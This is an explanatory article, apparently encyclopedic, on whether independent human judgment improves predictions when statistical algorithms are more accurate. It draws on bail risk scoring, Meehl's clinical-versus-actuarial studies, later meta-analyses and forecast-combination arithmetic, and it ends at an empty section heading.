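# Whether independent human judgment adds value when algorithms predict better

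## What does it mean that an algorithm predicts better than a person?

Many professions depend on predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will return to court, a patient will get worse, or a borrower will repay. For many of these outcomes, a statistical formula or an AI system predicts more accurately, on average, than the professionals do. The professionals usually still make the final decision, and researchers in psychology, economics, medicine and computer science disagree about what their judgment adds. Some hold that a person's own judgment brings facts, corrections and values that no formula contains, while others hold that it mostly makes a good prediction worse. The dispute goes back at least to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*.

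### A judge with a risk score

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on charges of cocaine and marijuana possession, two traffic violations and a gun offense. As McKay recounts in *Who decides?* (2025), District Court Judge Megan Thornton had to decide whether to let him wait for his trial at home or hold him unless he could pay bail. She set bail at $7,500. He could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

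Kentucky has scored defendants for risk in such cases since 1976. The form used from March 2011 to July 2013 had 12 yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and the judge saw only the risk level. For example, a defendant would get 13 points, a moderate risk, for having another case pending (7), having once failed to appear on a misdemeanor charge (2), having a history of drug abuse (2) and not having lived in the area for the past year (2). If the new charge were also a Class C felony, the total would rise to 14, a high risk.

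An algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction. Kentucky's form and large language models are both algorithms, while the narrower term "AI" fits systems that learned their procedure from data. The form uses mechanical combination, meaning that it combines pieces of evidence by a fixed rule. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) requires the output of such a rule to be exactly reproducible, so the same answers on the form must always give the same total. In clinical judgment, a person combines the evidence in their head. The term covers judges and loan officers as well as doctors. The two methods differ in how they combine evidence, but both can use the same kinds of evidence, such as test scores or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

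The points predict how likely an outcome is, but a judge still has to decide on bail and may also be given a recommendation. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, with no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring of defendants did not change, but judges now had advice on what to do with the score. For this reason, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, treats prediction and recommendation as separate influences on a judge.

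Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a threshold, the predicted risk above which a given action is recommended. Court records can show how many defendants with 14 points fail to return to court, but not how many such failures would justify jailing a person who would have returned.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) distinguish two reasons a judge might override an algorithm's recommendation. She may think the score is wrong about this defendant, or she may accept the score but want to release more or fewer people than the threshold would. Both kinds of override look the same in the court file, but a judge who only wants a different release rate is not claiming to predict better than the algorithm.

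A judge has more information than the algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment, a score used statewide in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, has nine inputs covering age, the current offense, criminal history and past court appearances. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from APPR, the organisation that helps courts adopt the score, judges typically also have information on the strength of the evidence, family ties, employment, housing and mental health, and may hear from lawyers and victims. Such facts are private information if they bear on the outcome and are available to the person but not to the algorithm.

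Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, put the situation into two short formulas:

algorithm's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded data, which both the judge and the algorithm can use. U stands for what only the judge can observe, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, meaning variation in judgments that is unrelated to the outcome, for example because the judge is tired or a defendant's manner is striking but uninformative. A person in the courtroom takes in U and ε together. The functions f and g also differ, so a judge and an algorithm with identical data could still reach different predictions.

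Noise is not the same as bias, which is the average error. Suppose that 20 percent of a certain kind of defendant get into trouble after release, and two judges read the same file. If both put the risk at 30 percent, they have a bias of 10 points and no noise. If one says 10 percent and the other 30, their average is correct, so the bias is zero, but the noise is 10 points. The mean squared error is 100 in both cases, in line with the equation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman cites in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

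mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Kahneman adds that we can detect noise only by comparing many judgments. A fixed rule gives the same number for the same file, so it has no noise, though it may well be biased.

If the judge reads "high risk" before she has formed a view, her estimate may partly repeat the score. In a human-first workflow, she records her own judgment before she sees the algorithm's output, so the court has two separately formed predictions for the same defendant.

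### Better on average, at something, by some measure

An algorithm predicts better than a person if it is more accurate on average across many cases. It can still be wrong about the man in Fayette County when the judge is right. Some practitioners conclude that averages are irrelevant to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds and how many people die of it. She would not accept the reply that percentages make no difference because she is unique. Nobody can tell her beforehand how her own operation will turn out, so the percentages are her best guide.

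The claim also concerns a particular outcome. The Public Safety Assessment separately estimates the risk of three outcomes: failure to appear, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. An algorithm could predict missed court dates better than a judge but predict violence worse. The last two outcomes are also arrests, which are not the same as crimes.

We still need a way to measure which predicts better. Imagine ten defendants, all released, so that their outcomes can be checked later. (In a real court, outcomes are visible only for the defendants the judge released, which is known as the problem of selective labels.) "Trouble" means a missed court date or a new arrest, and the algorithm forecasts trouble at 14 points or more. The judge works human-first.

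| Defendant | Points | Algorithm's forecast | Judge's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no trouble | no trouble | no trouble |
| B | 3 | no trouble | trouble (wrong) | no trouble |
| C | 5 | no trouble | no trouble | no trouble |
| D | 6 | no trouble | trouble (wrong) | no trouble |
| E | 8 | no trouble | no trouble | no trouble |
| F | 12 | no trouble (wrong) | trouble | trouble |
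| G | 14 | trouble (wrong) | no trouble | no trouble |
| H | 17 | trouble | no trouble (wrong) | trouble |
| I | 19 | trouble | no trouble (wrong) | trouble |
| J | 21 | trouble | trouble | trouble |

The algorithm is right eight times and the judge six. A false positive is a forecast of trouble that never comes, and the algorithm makes one (G) while the judge makes two (B and D). A false negative is a forecast of no trouble that turns out to be wrong, and the algorithm makes one (F) while the judge makes two (H and I). In a bail court, a false positive may mean jail for someone who would have come back, and a false negative may mean a new victim, so the total number of errors leaves out important differences between them.

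Accuracy can also mislead because a forecaster can score well without telling one defendant from another. Someone who forecast "no trouble" for all ten would also be right six times. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95 percent accurate.

For that reason researchers often measure how well a predictor ranks cases. Pairing each of the four defendants who got into trouble with each of the six who did not makes 24 pairs. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs in which the defendant who got into trouble is rated the higher risk, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The algorithm ranks every pair correctly except F and G, so it scores 23/24, or about 0.96. The judge's yes-or-no forecasts score 14/24, or about 0.58, and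 the blanket forecast of "no trouble" scores exactly 0.5.

The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but any decision does. Lowering the threshold to 12 points lets the algorithm catch F, but it still wrongly flags G. Raising it to 15 clears G, but the algorithm still misses F. No threshold gets both right, because G has more points than F. Another measure, calibration, compares the predicted percentages with what happens. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 10 percent get into trouble. A predictor can rank people well and still overestimate everyone's risk.

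The judge is right and the algorithm wrong about two defendants, F and G. She may have learned in the courtroom that F was about to lose his home and that G's sister would drive him to every hearing, or she may have been lucky. We can't tell which from ten cases, or from the totals of eight and six. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical example in which an expert predicts much worse than an algorithm but has information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data.

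### Two standards for the pair

Now let the judge see the score and have the final say. With a yes-or-no forecast every override either repairs an error or creates one, so

right answers of the pair = right answers of the algorithm + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

The judge disagrees with the algorithm about six defendants. If she overrides it every time, the pair gets 8 + 2 − 4 = 6 right, the same as she gets alone. If she defers to it on G, H and I but overrides it on B, D and F, the pair gets 8 + 1 − 2 = 7 right, which is better than the judge alone but worse than the algorithm alone. The pair gets more than eight right only if her correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones.

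Seven out of ten is therefore a success or a failure depending on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where the pair does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Most of the literature calls the second case complementarity. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) defines it using average loss, a general measure of error. The pair's loss must be lower than that of either the person or the AI alone.

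Comparing people who use an algorithm with people working alone is the sensible test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where the algorithm could be used alone, finding that AI improved doctors' diagnoses doesn't show whether the AI would have done better without the doctors. Many experiments cannot answer that question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone, but the experimenters had also measured the AI by itself for only 171 of them.

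### Two roles for the person

So far the judge has made the final decision, but her forecast could instead be one more item on the form. Suppose the rule adds 4 points whenever the judge, before seeing the score, forecasts trouble, and the threshold moves from 14 to 16. F rises from 12 to 16 and reaches the threshold, while G stays at 14 and now falls below it. The judge wrongly forecasts trouble for B and D, but the added points bring them only to 7 and 10. She misses H and I, but they have enough points without her forecast. The rule now gets all ten cases right, whereas the judge got six right when the same ten forecasts were the final decisions.

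The weight and threshold in this example were chosen to fit ten known outcomes, which is easy to do. A real rule needs a weight and threshold that are derived from past cases and still work on new ones. How much such a rule can improve predictions depends on the error correlation between judge and algorithm, meaning the extent to which they err on the same cases and in the same direction, which never happens in the table.

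Critics of clinical judgment have long accepted that a person's judgment can be an input to a formula. Grove and Meehl allow a skilled clinician's rating to be included like any other fact. But they reject the reply that a profession "uses both" methods. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and refuse him, so it needs some way to decide which prediction to follow.

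*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a formal way to use a person's prediction as an input. The procedure first sorts cases into groups within which the available models cannot tell high risks from low ones. Within each group, it then learns from past outcomes how to turn the expert's prediction into a forecast. If the expert's predictions are unrelated to outcomes in a group, the forecast there should hardly depend on them. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), the relevant question is often whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm feasible in a given setting, not whether people beat a particular algorithm on average.

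A person who overrides an algorithm too often and in the wrong cases may still make forecasts containing information that the algorithm could use. Evidence that people make poor final decisions therefore doesn't count against using their judgments as inputs. A useful forecast also doesn't by itself justify giving the forecaster the final decision. Most experiments test people as final deciders. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined in 2024, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

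### The rival claims

Defenders of human judgment make several arguments. People have information the algorithm lacks, or can draw better conclusions from the same data. They can catch failures caused by a wrong entry in the record or a case unlike any the algorithm's designers had data on. Decisions also involve values, and a predicted risk does not determine how much risk is acceptable or what else should count. People can game a fixed formula by changing their answers once they learn what earns points, while a person's discretion is harder to anticipate. Someone should also be accountable for the decision, which means giving reasons, hearing objections and taking the blame.

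The opposing claim is that once a good algorithm exists, human judgment mostly adds noise. On this view, a judge gains little from seeing information the algorithm lacks, because she cannot reliably tell a revealing fact from a merely vivid one. Angelova and colleagues describe this risk in bail decisions, where discretion may bring back the biases and mistakes that led courts to adopt algorithms. If this view is right, it defeats the argument from private information and weakens the one from catching failures. The arguments from values and accountability could still hold, even if every override made the predictions worse.

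## How strong is the evidence that formulas beat expert judges?

The claim that human judgment mostly adds noise draws on a century of studies in which professionals and formulas predicted the same cases. Paul Meehl collected the early ones in his 1954 book. He asked only whether a rule built from past frequencies predicts better than a professional who thinks the case over, given a fixed set of data about a person and a short list of possible outcomes.

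### What Meehl compared

Meehl drew on about 20 studies. In the oldest, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess listed 21 facts about each of them, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

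Prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts made their own predictions. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone. In Recht's figures, which cover two of the psychiatrists, the count was marginally better at predicting success too, with 86 percent correct against 85 percent for the better psychiatrist.

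In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of those, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview with each student. They did about as well as the equation for women, but the equation did better for men, improving predicted variance (the share of the differences in grades that a prediction accounts for) by 8 percent.

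The widest gap came from a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Phyllis Wittman built a 30-item scale and weighted the items by her reading of earlier research. Across 343 patients and five grades of outcome, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45 percent. The staff also helped judge the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, so the same kind of impression that the staff used to make poor predictions in conference predicted well when a fixed rule combined it with the other items.

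In all of the 20 or so studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. He had counted one as favoring the professionals, but a later correction to its statistics made it a tie.

Meehl did not want to do away with clinicians, though many readers thought he did. As Recht points out, Meehl limited the finding to questions with a few possible answers and to data that can go into a formula, and he considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. He also accepted that a clinician may notice something that no table contains. He insisted only that somebody check how often guesses based on such observations come true, so that, in the closing words of his book, "always the actuary will have the final word."

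### What the later reviews found

Meehl's book prompted many new comparisons. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed them in 1989 and came to the same conclusion. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger review. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about the health or behavior of the same people. They found 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons. The forecasters included doctors, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees.

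Grove's team counted a study as favoring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the professionals. Those eight had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the professionals' extra information. Across all the studies, the formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate.

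Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because a formula is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to use the formula, but it does not make the professionals less accurate, and in nearly half of the studies they predicted about as well as the formula.

A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. Across the 48 comparisons in its strictest sample, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, 52 percent of these comparisons favored the statistical method, 38 percent were about even, and 10 percent favored the clinicians. For hiring and university admissions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reported in 2013 that experts lost accuracy when they combined the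 data in their heads, even if they knew the job and the organization well. Combining the data mechanically improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 percent. These reviews share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate data.

Many of those studies are also old. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (2021), Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews on violence and reoffending. The reviews all favored structured methods, but none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. Two-thirds of the primary studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had a high risk of bias. Many used a legal or administrative decision in place of a professional's prediction, although a parole board may refuse release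 for reasons other than risk.

The same group, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), then made the missing comparison in *Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate Than Unstructured Judgments ...?* They registered their plan in advance and included only studies that tested both methods directly, 31 in all, with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better, and the advantage remained after the researchers allowed for risk of bias. This much stricter test supports the direction of the old finding for offending, but the average advantages of 10 and 13 percent still come from the earlier literature.

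Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. Doctors can use short prediction rules to judge whether a patient is likely to have a particular disease. In the few studies that compared these rules with doctors' own judgment, the rules were rarely better. The two mostly differed in their thresholds, so whichever cleared more patients also missed more disease.

### Why simple formulas win

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. Take a group of defendants who look identical in the recorded data, and suppose that 30 percent of them get into trouble. If a forecaster gives all of them the same probability *p*, the average squared error is

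0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*²

The average squared error is smallest, at 0.21, when the forecast *p* equals the group's own rate of 0.3. An actuarial table supplies that rate, provided the future resembles the past. Suppose a judge instead forecasts 0.1 for half of the group and 0.5 for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Her forecasts also average 0.3, but her error is 0.25. Her noise adds the extra 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 distance between each forecast and the average.

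The proof assumes that people with identical data must get identical predictions, so it does not apply to a judge with private information. If she can tell which members of the group are heading for trouble, she can beat 0.21, but the only way to find out whether she does is to count her successes.

A formula can also be fitted to the results of a thousand past cases at once, while an expert meets cases one at a time, often never learns how they ended, and tends to remember the successes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes adds that some predictions make themselves come true. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it carelessly and so get a bad tip. An admissions officer may take credit for a student who did well largely because of the program. These problems may explain why, in the 136 studies, neither experience nor years of training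 did much to reduce the formula's advantage.

Yet a formula can beat an expert even if nobody has fitted it to outcomes. Dawes calls a model "improper" if its weights are not the best possible ones, for example if they are all equal. The next table shows how such a model can win. Five applicants have a test score and a grade average, both on a common scale where 0 is average. Their later results depend 60 percent on the test and 40 percent on grades. The equal-weight model wrongly gives each 50 percent. The expert's weights average exactly 60 and 40 percent, but they vary from file to file because she is swayed by a striking test score in one and by the grades in another.

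| Applicant | Test | Grades | Equal-weight prediction | Expert's weight on test | Expert's prediction | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.8 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +2 | 1.5 | 30% | 1.7 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 30% | −0.7 | 4 |
| D | −1 | +1 | 0.0 | 90% | −0.8 | 3 |
| E | −2 | −2 | −2.0 | 60% | −2.0 | 5 |

The equal-weight model ranks all five correctly. The expert wrongly ranks A above B and C above D. She knows more about the problem than the model captures, but her ranking is worse because she applies that knowledge inconsistently. For the same reason, a formula that copies an expert's average weights usually predicts better than the expert.

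Dawes found the same pattern in real data. He compared human judges with formulas that used equal weights, random weights (except that each fact had to count in the right direction), or weights fitted to one part of the data and tested on another. The figures are correlations with the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What they predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
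|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 Illinois graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even the random weights did better than the average judge. Small errors in the weights matter little as long as every fact counts in the right direction, because the totals still rank people in much the same order. Equal weights beat fitted ones in the two sets of student data, and sample size is a likely reason. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per weight before trusting fitted weights. The Illinois data had nine students per weight, while the psychiatric data, where fitted weights beat equal ones, had 78 patients per weight.

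The Oregon result is the most quoted and the least reliable. The committee changed its rating scale from year to year, so its correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students. All the correlations are also modest. Equal weights, with a correlation of 0.48, account for about 23 percent of the differences between students, and the committee's ratings account for about 4 percent. A dean who saw similar figures told Dawes, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming some other method could predict the rest, and that nobody had found one.

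People were still essential in these studies, since they chose the facts and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes gives the example of a study of 193 patients who died of Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors examined biopsies, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

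### Were the contests fair?

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. This weakens the objection from defenders of clinical judgment that the experts had to work from limited information, without the interviews they normally rely on. Sarbin's counselors met every student and still didn't beat the formula, and Grove's team found that clinicians did relatively worse in studies where the data included an interview. Those studies may differ from the others in other ways, so they don't prove that interviews do harm, but they make it hard to argue that experts lost because they couldn't meet the person.

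Many of the tasks were also artificial. Dawes concedes that first-year grades and diagnostic labels are short-term and rather shallow outcomes. He answers that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody has explained why formulas should lose more accuracy over time than experts do. This is a fair reply to someone who asserts that experts would predict better on deeper questions, but it leaves those questions untested. The comparisons also required a prediction in every case. Grove's team excluded those in which only the clinicians could decline to predict, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. In practice, a doctor can often wait a day or order another test, and knowing when to do so is a skill these studies did not measure.

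Dawes checked whether the researchers had picked mediocre experts or hidden outstanding ones in an average. Of the 29 clinicians who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, only 5 did better than a formula with equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula. In a study of bankruptcy, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would fail. Dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities gave the right answer for 48 firms, and only 9 of the officers did better. Those nine could be identified only afterwards, and some may have been lucky.

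Selective publication is harder to rule out. Grove's team counted published studies, and researchers may have left some results unpublished. But Meehl's book had alarmed clinicians, so they had good reason to publish any study in which clinicians clearly beat formulas. Dawes remarked that by 1979 the critics had had 25 years to produce such a study.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday. Then we learn that he broke his leg and is in a hip cast. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare, so anyone who sticks to its prediction will be wrong. Grove and Meehl add that although each such fact is uncommon, there are many different ones, and together they could affect a sizable group of cases.

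They doubt, however, that parole boards and therapists often see anything comparable to a hip cast. Anyone can verify the cast, and everyone agrees on what it prevents. If a board member thinks a prisoner has had a change of heart, both the change and its effect on reoffending are uncertain.

Grove and Meehl also argue that clinician and formula can differ in accuracy only because of the cases where they disagree, as with the judge's overrides in Kentucky. If clinicians usually spotted real broken legs in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and in study after study they don't. An exact tie would mean that clinicians were right as often as wrong when they disagreed with the formula.

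There is some direct evidence that people override algorithms too readily. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people predicted MBA students' success from data such as grades and work experience. Participants were paid for accuracy and had seen in practice rounds that an algorithm generally did far better than they did, but most still relied on their own predictions. The researchers suggested that the algorithm's occasional silly mistakes had made a stronger impression than the participants' own more frequent ones. The article also reports that in "freestyle" chess, where players may consult computers, some grandmasters lost because they overruled the machine too often, while the best players overruled it only a handful of times per game.

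The arithmetic does not show that every kind of override is a mistake, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. In many disagreements, the clinician has no special fact and has merely weighed the same evidence differently, or inconsistently. Suppose she disagrees with the formula in 20 yes-or-no cases. In 4 of them she has seen a real broken leg, and she is right every time. In the other 16 she has only weighed the evidence differently, and she is right 5 times. She gets 9 of the 20 right and the formula gets 11, even though every broken leg was real. She would get 15 right if she overrode the formula only in the 4 broken-leg cases, and 5 if she overrode it only in the other 16.

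In 1996, Grove and Meehl suggested teaching clinicians to follow the formula in general and to override it only in a clear-cut "broken leg" case, where the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. They wrote that it was very important to know whether clinicians can tell these cases from the rest, and that they knew of no study that had addressed the question.

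## How can a less accurate forecaster improve a combined forecast?

Under Grove and Meehl's advice, a clinician must either follow the formula or override it in each case. When the forecasts are numbers, a weighted average can combine them instead, so nobody has to decide case by case whether the clinician has spotted a real exception to the formula.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a patient will spend 6 days in hospital, a nurse predicts 9, and the patient goes home after 7. The nurse was off by two days and the algorithm by one. Because one forecast was too low and the other too high, an average with two-thirds of the weight on the algorithm and one-third on the nurse would have been exactly right. One patient is little evidence, since the nurse could as easily have erred in the same direction as the algorithm. The value of her forecasts depends on how often the two errors offset each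 other over many patients and on how much weight her forecasts get.

### The best weight for a weaker forecaster

In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its true weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010 reprint), with making the idea of combining estimates popular among forecasters. Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

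Bates and Granger assumed that both forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero. (With a record of past errors, a constant bias is easy to subtract.) Call the spread of the algorithm's errors sA and the spread of the human's errors sH. Spread here means the standard deviation, which for an unbiased forecaster is the square root of the mean squared error. The error correlation r is 1 if the two errors always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. If the human forecast gets weight *w* and the algorithm's gets 1 − *w*, the mean squared error of the combination is

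*w*²·sH² + (1 − *w*)²·sA² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)·r·sA·sH

Splitting the weight makes the first two terms small, because the square of a fraction is smaller than the fraction. With equal weights, each forecaster's squared error counts for only a quarter. The third term adds back the errors that the two have in common. Plotted against *w*, the whole expression is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

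2*w*·sH² − 2(1 − *w*)·sA² + 2(1 − 2*w*)·r·sA·sH = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight on the human:

best *w* = (sA² − r·sA·sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH)

The denominator is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts, which is positive unless they always agree. The best weight is therefore positive exactly when r is below sA/sH. In that case, the actual stay tends to differ from the algorithm's forecast in the same direction as the nurse's forecast does. For example, when she predicts a longer stay than the algorithm does, the algorithm's forecast is too short on average.

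If the algorithm's spread is 1 day, the nurse's is 1.5 days, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the nurse is (1 − 0.45)/(1 + 2.25 − 0.9), or about 0.23. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The algorithm alone has a spread of 1 day in every case.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the nurse | Spread with the best weight | Spread with equal weights |
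|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 0.98 | 1.19 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the nurse's forecast cuts the spread from 1 to about 0.93 if it gets the best weight. With equal weights the spread is about 1.02, so the hospital would do better to ignore her forecast. The curve is symmetrical around the best weight, so her forecast helps at any weight up to twice the best one, here about 47 percent, and does harm beyond that. A planner who adjusts a sales forecast by hand chooses such a weight by feel, and can move the number in the right direction but too far. If combined forecasts turn out worse than the algorithm's, the human input may have been useless, or it may have been useful but weighted too heavily.

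### Noise, copying and shared mistakes

Random noise in the nurse's forecasts lowers the best weight to give them. Suppose it doubles her spread to 3 days without changing what she knows. The product r·sA·sH stays at 0.45 because the new noise is unrelated to the algorithm's errors. The numerator of the best weight stays at 0.55, while the denominator rises from 2.35 to 9.1. The best weight on her forecast falls to 6 percent, and the best possible spread is 0.98 days. Equal weights would give a spread of 1.65 days.

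So noise alone never reduces the best weight to zero, though it can make the gain too small to justify asking for the forecast. Noise also lowers the error correlation, in this case from 0.3 to 0.15, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that a forecaster has private information.

If the nurse instead starts from the algorithm's number and adds random variation, her error is the algorithm's error plus noise. Then r equals sA/sH and the best weight on her forecast is zero, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) note in *Too similar to combine?* She would still look like a fairly good forecaster, because the algorithm's number is a good forecast. Avoiding this problem is a statistical reason for the human-first workflow.

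At still higher correlations, the best weight for the nurse's forecast becomes negative, because the two forecasts usually miss in the same direction and the nurse's misses by more. If the algorithm predicts 6 days and the nurse 9, both are probably too high, and the best forecast in the example with a correlation of 0.8 is about 5.3, which is below both. The nurse's forecast is then useful only for judging how far to correct the algorithm's. Radchenko and colleagues warn that when two forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors are highly correlated, a small mistake in measuring accuracy or correlation can flip the weight from strongly positive to strongly negative. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero for this reason.

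### Why simple averages often win

In practice, a hospital would have to estimate sA, sH and r from past patients, and the estimates could be wrong. Wang and colleagues found broad agreement, across five decades of research, that simple averages are hard to beat. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights fitted to past errors should do better. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data, and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts.

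Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain it by treating the weight itself as uncertain. In the simplest case, where the errors in estimating the weight are unrelated to the forecasts, the uncertainty adds this amount to the mean squared error:

variance of the weight × variance of the gap between the forecasts

Equal weights aren't estimated, so they avoid estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. In Dawes's student data, equal weights also predicted better than fitted ones when there were few cases per weight.

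Whether an estimated weight beats equal weights depends on how much the forecasters differ in accuracy. Suppose the correlation is again 0.3, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the hospital estimates the weight from ten past patients. If the nurse is as accurate as the algorithm, both with a spread of 1, equal weights are best and give a combined spread of 0.81, while the estimated weight gives about 0.86. If the nurse's spread is 1.5, the estimated weight does better even with only ten patients, giving about 0.99 compared with 1.02 for equal weights. With 100 patients, the estimated weight gives 0.94, close to the best possible 0.93.

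The success of simple averages is therefore a poor argument for giving a person half the weight alongside a much more accurate algorithm. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Smith and Wallis's finding that a simple average can beat estimated weights if the best weights are close to equal. Most of this literature combines statistical models, which often use similar methods and overlapping data. Wang and colleagues note that adding inaccurate forecasts can make an average worse. In the arithmetic above, equal weights make the combined forecast less accurate than the algorithm alone whenever the nurse's spread is more than 1.73 times the algorithm's, even if their errors are unrelated.

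Equal weights can also look better than they are because differences between weightings are hard to detect. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), variability in the underlying models can easily hide large differences that come from the weights. Some fitted weights do beat equal weights. Radchenko and colleagues combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using a tuned limit on how negative a weight could be. Their combinations improved on equal weights by more than 10 percent for inflation and more than 20 percent for unemployment.

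As a compromise, Smith and Wallis recommended ignoring the error correlation and weighting each forecaster by the inverse of their mean squared error, which would give the nurse 31 percent of the weight. This works only when the errors are weakly correlated. If the true correlation is 0.3, the combined spread is 0.94, almost as good as with the best weight. If it is 0.8, the same weights give a spread of 1.10, which is worse than the algorithm alone.

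### Yes-or-no decisions and labels

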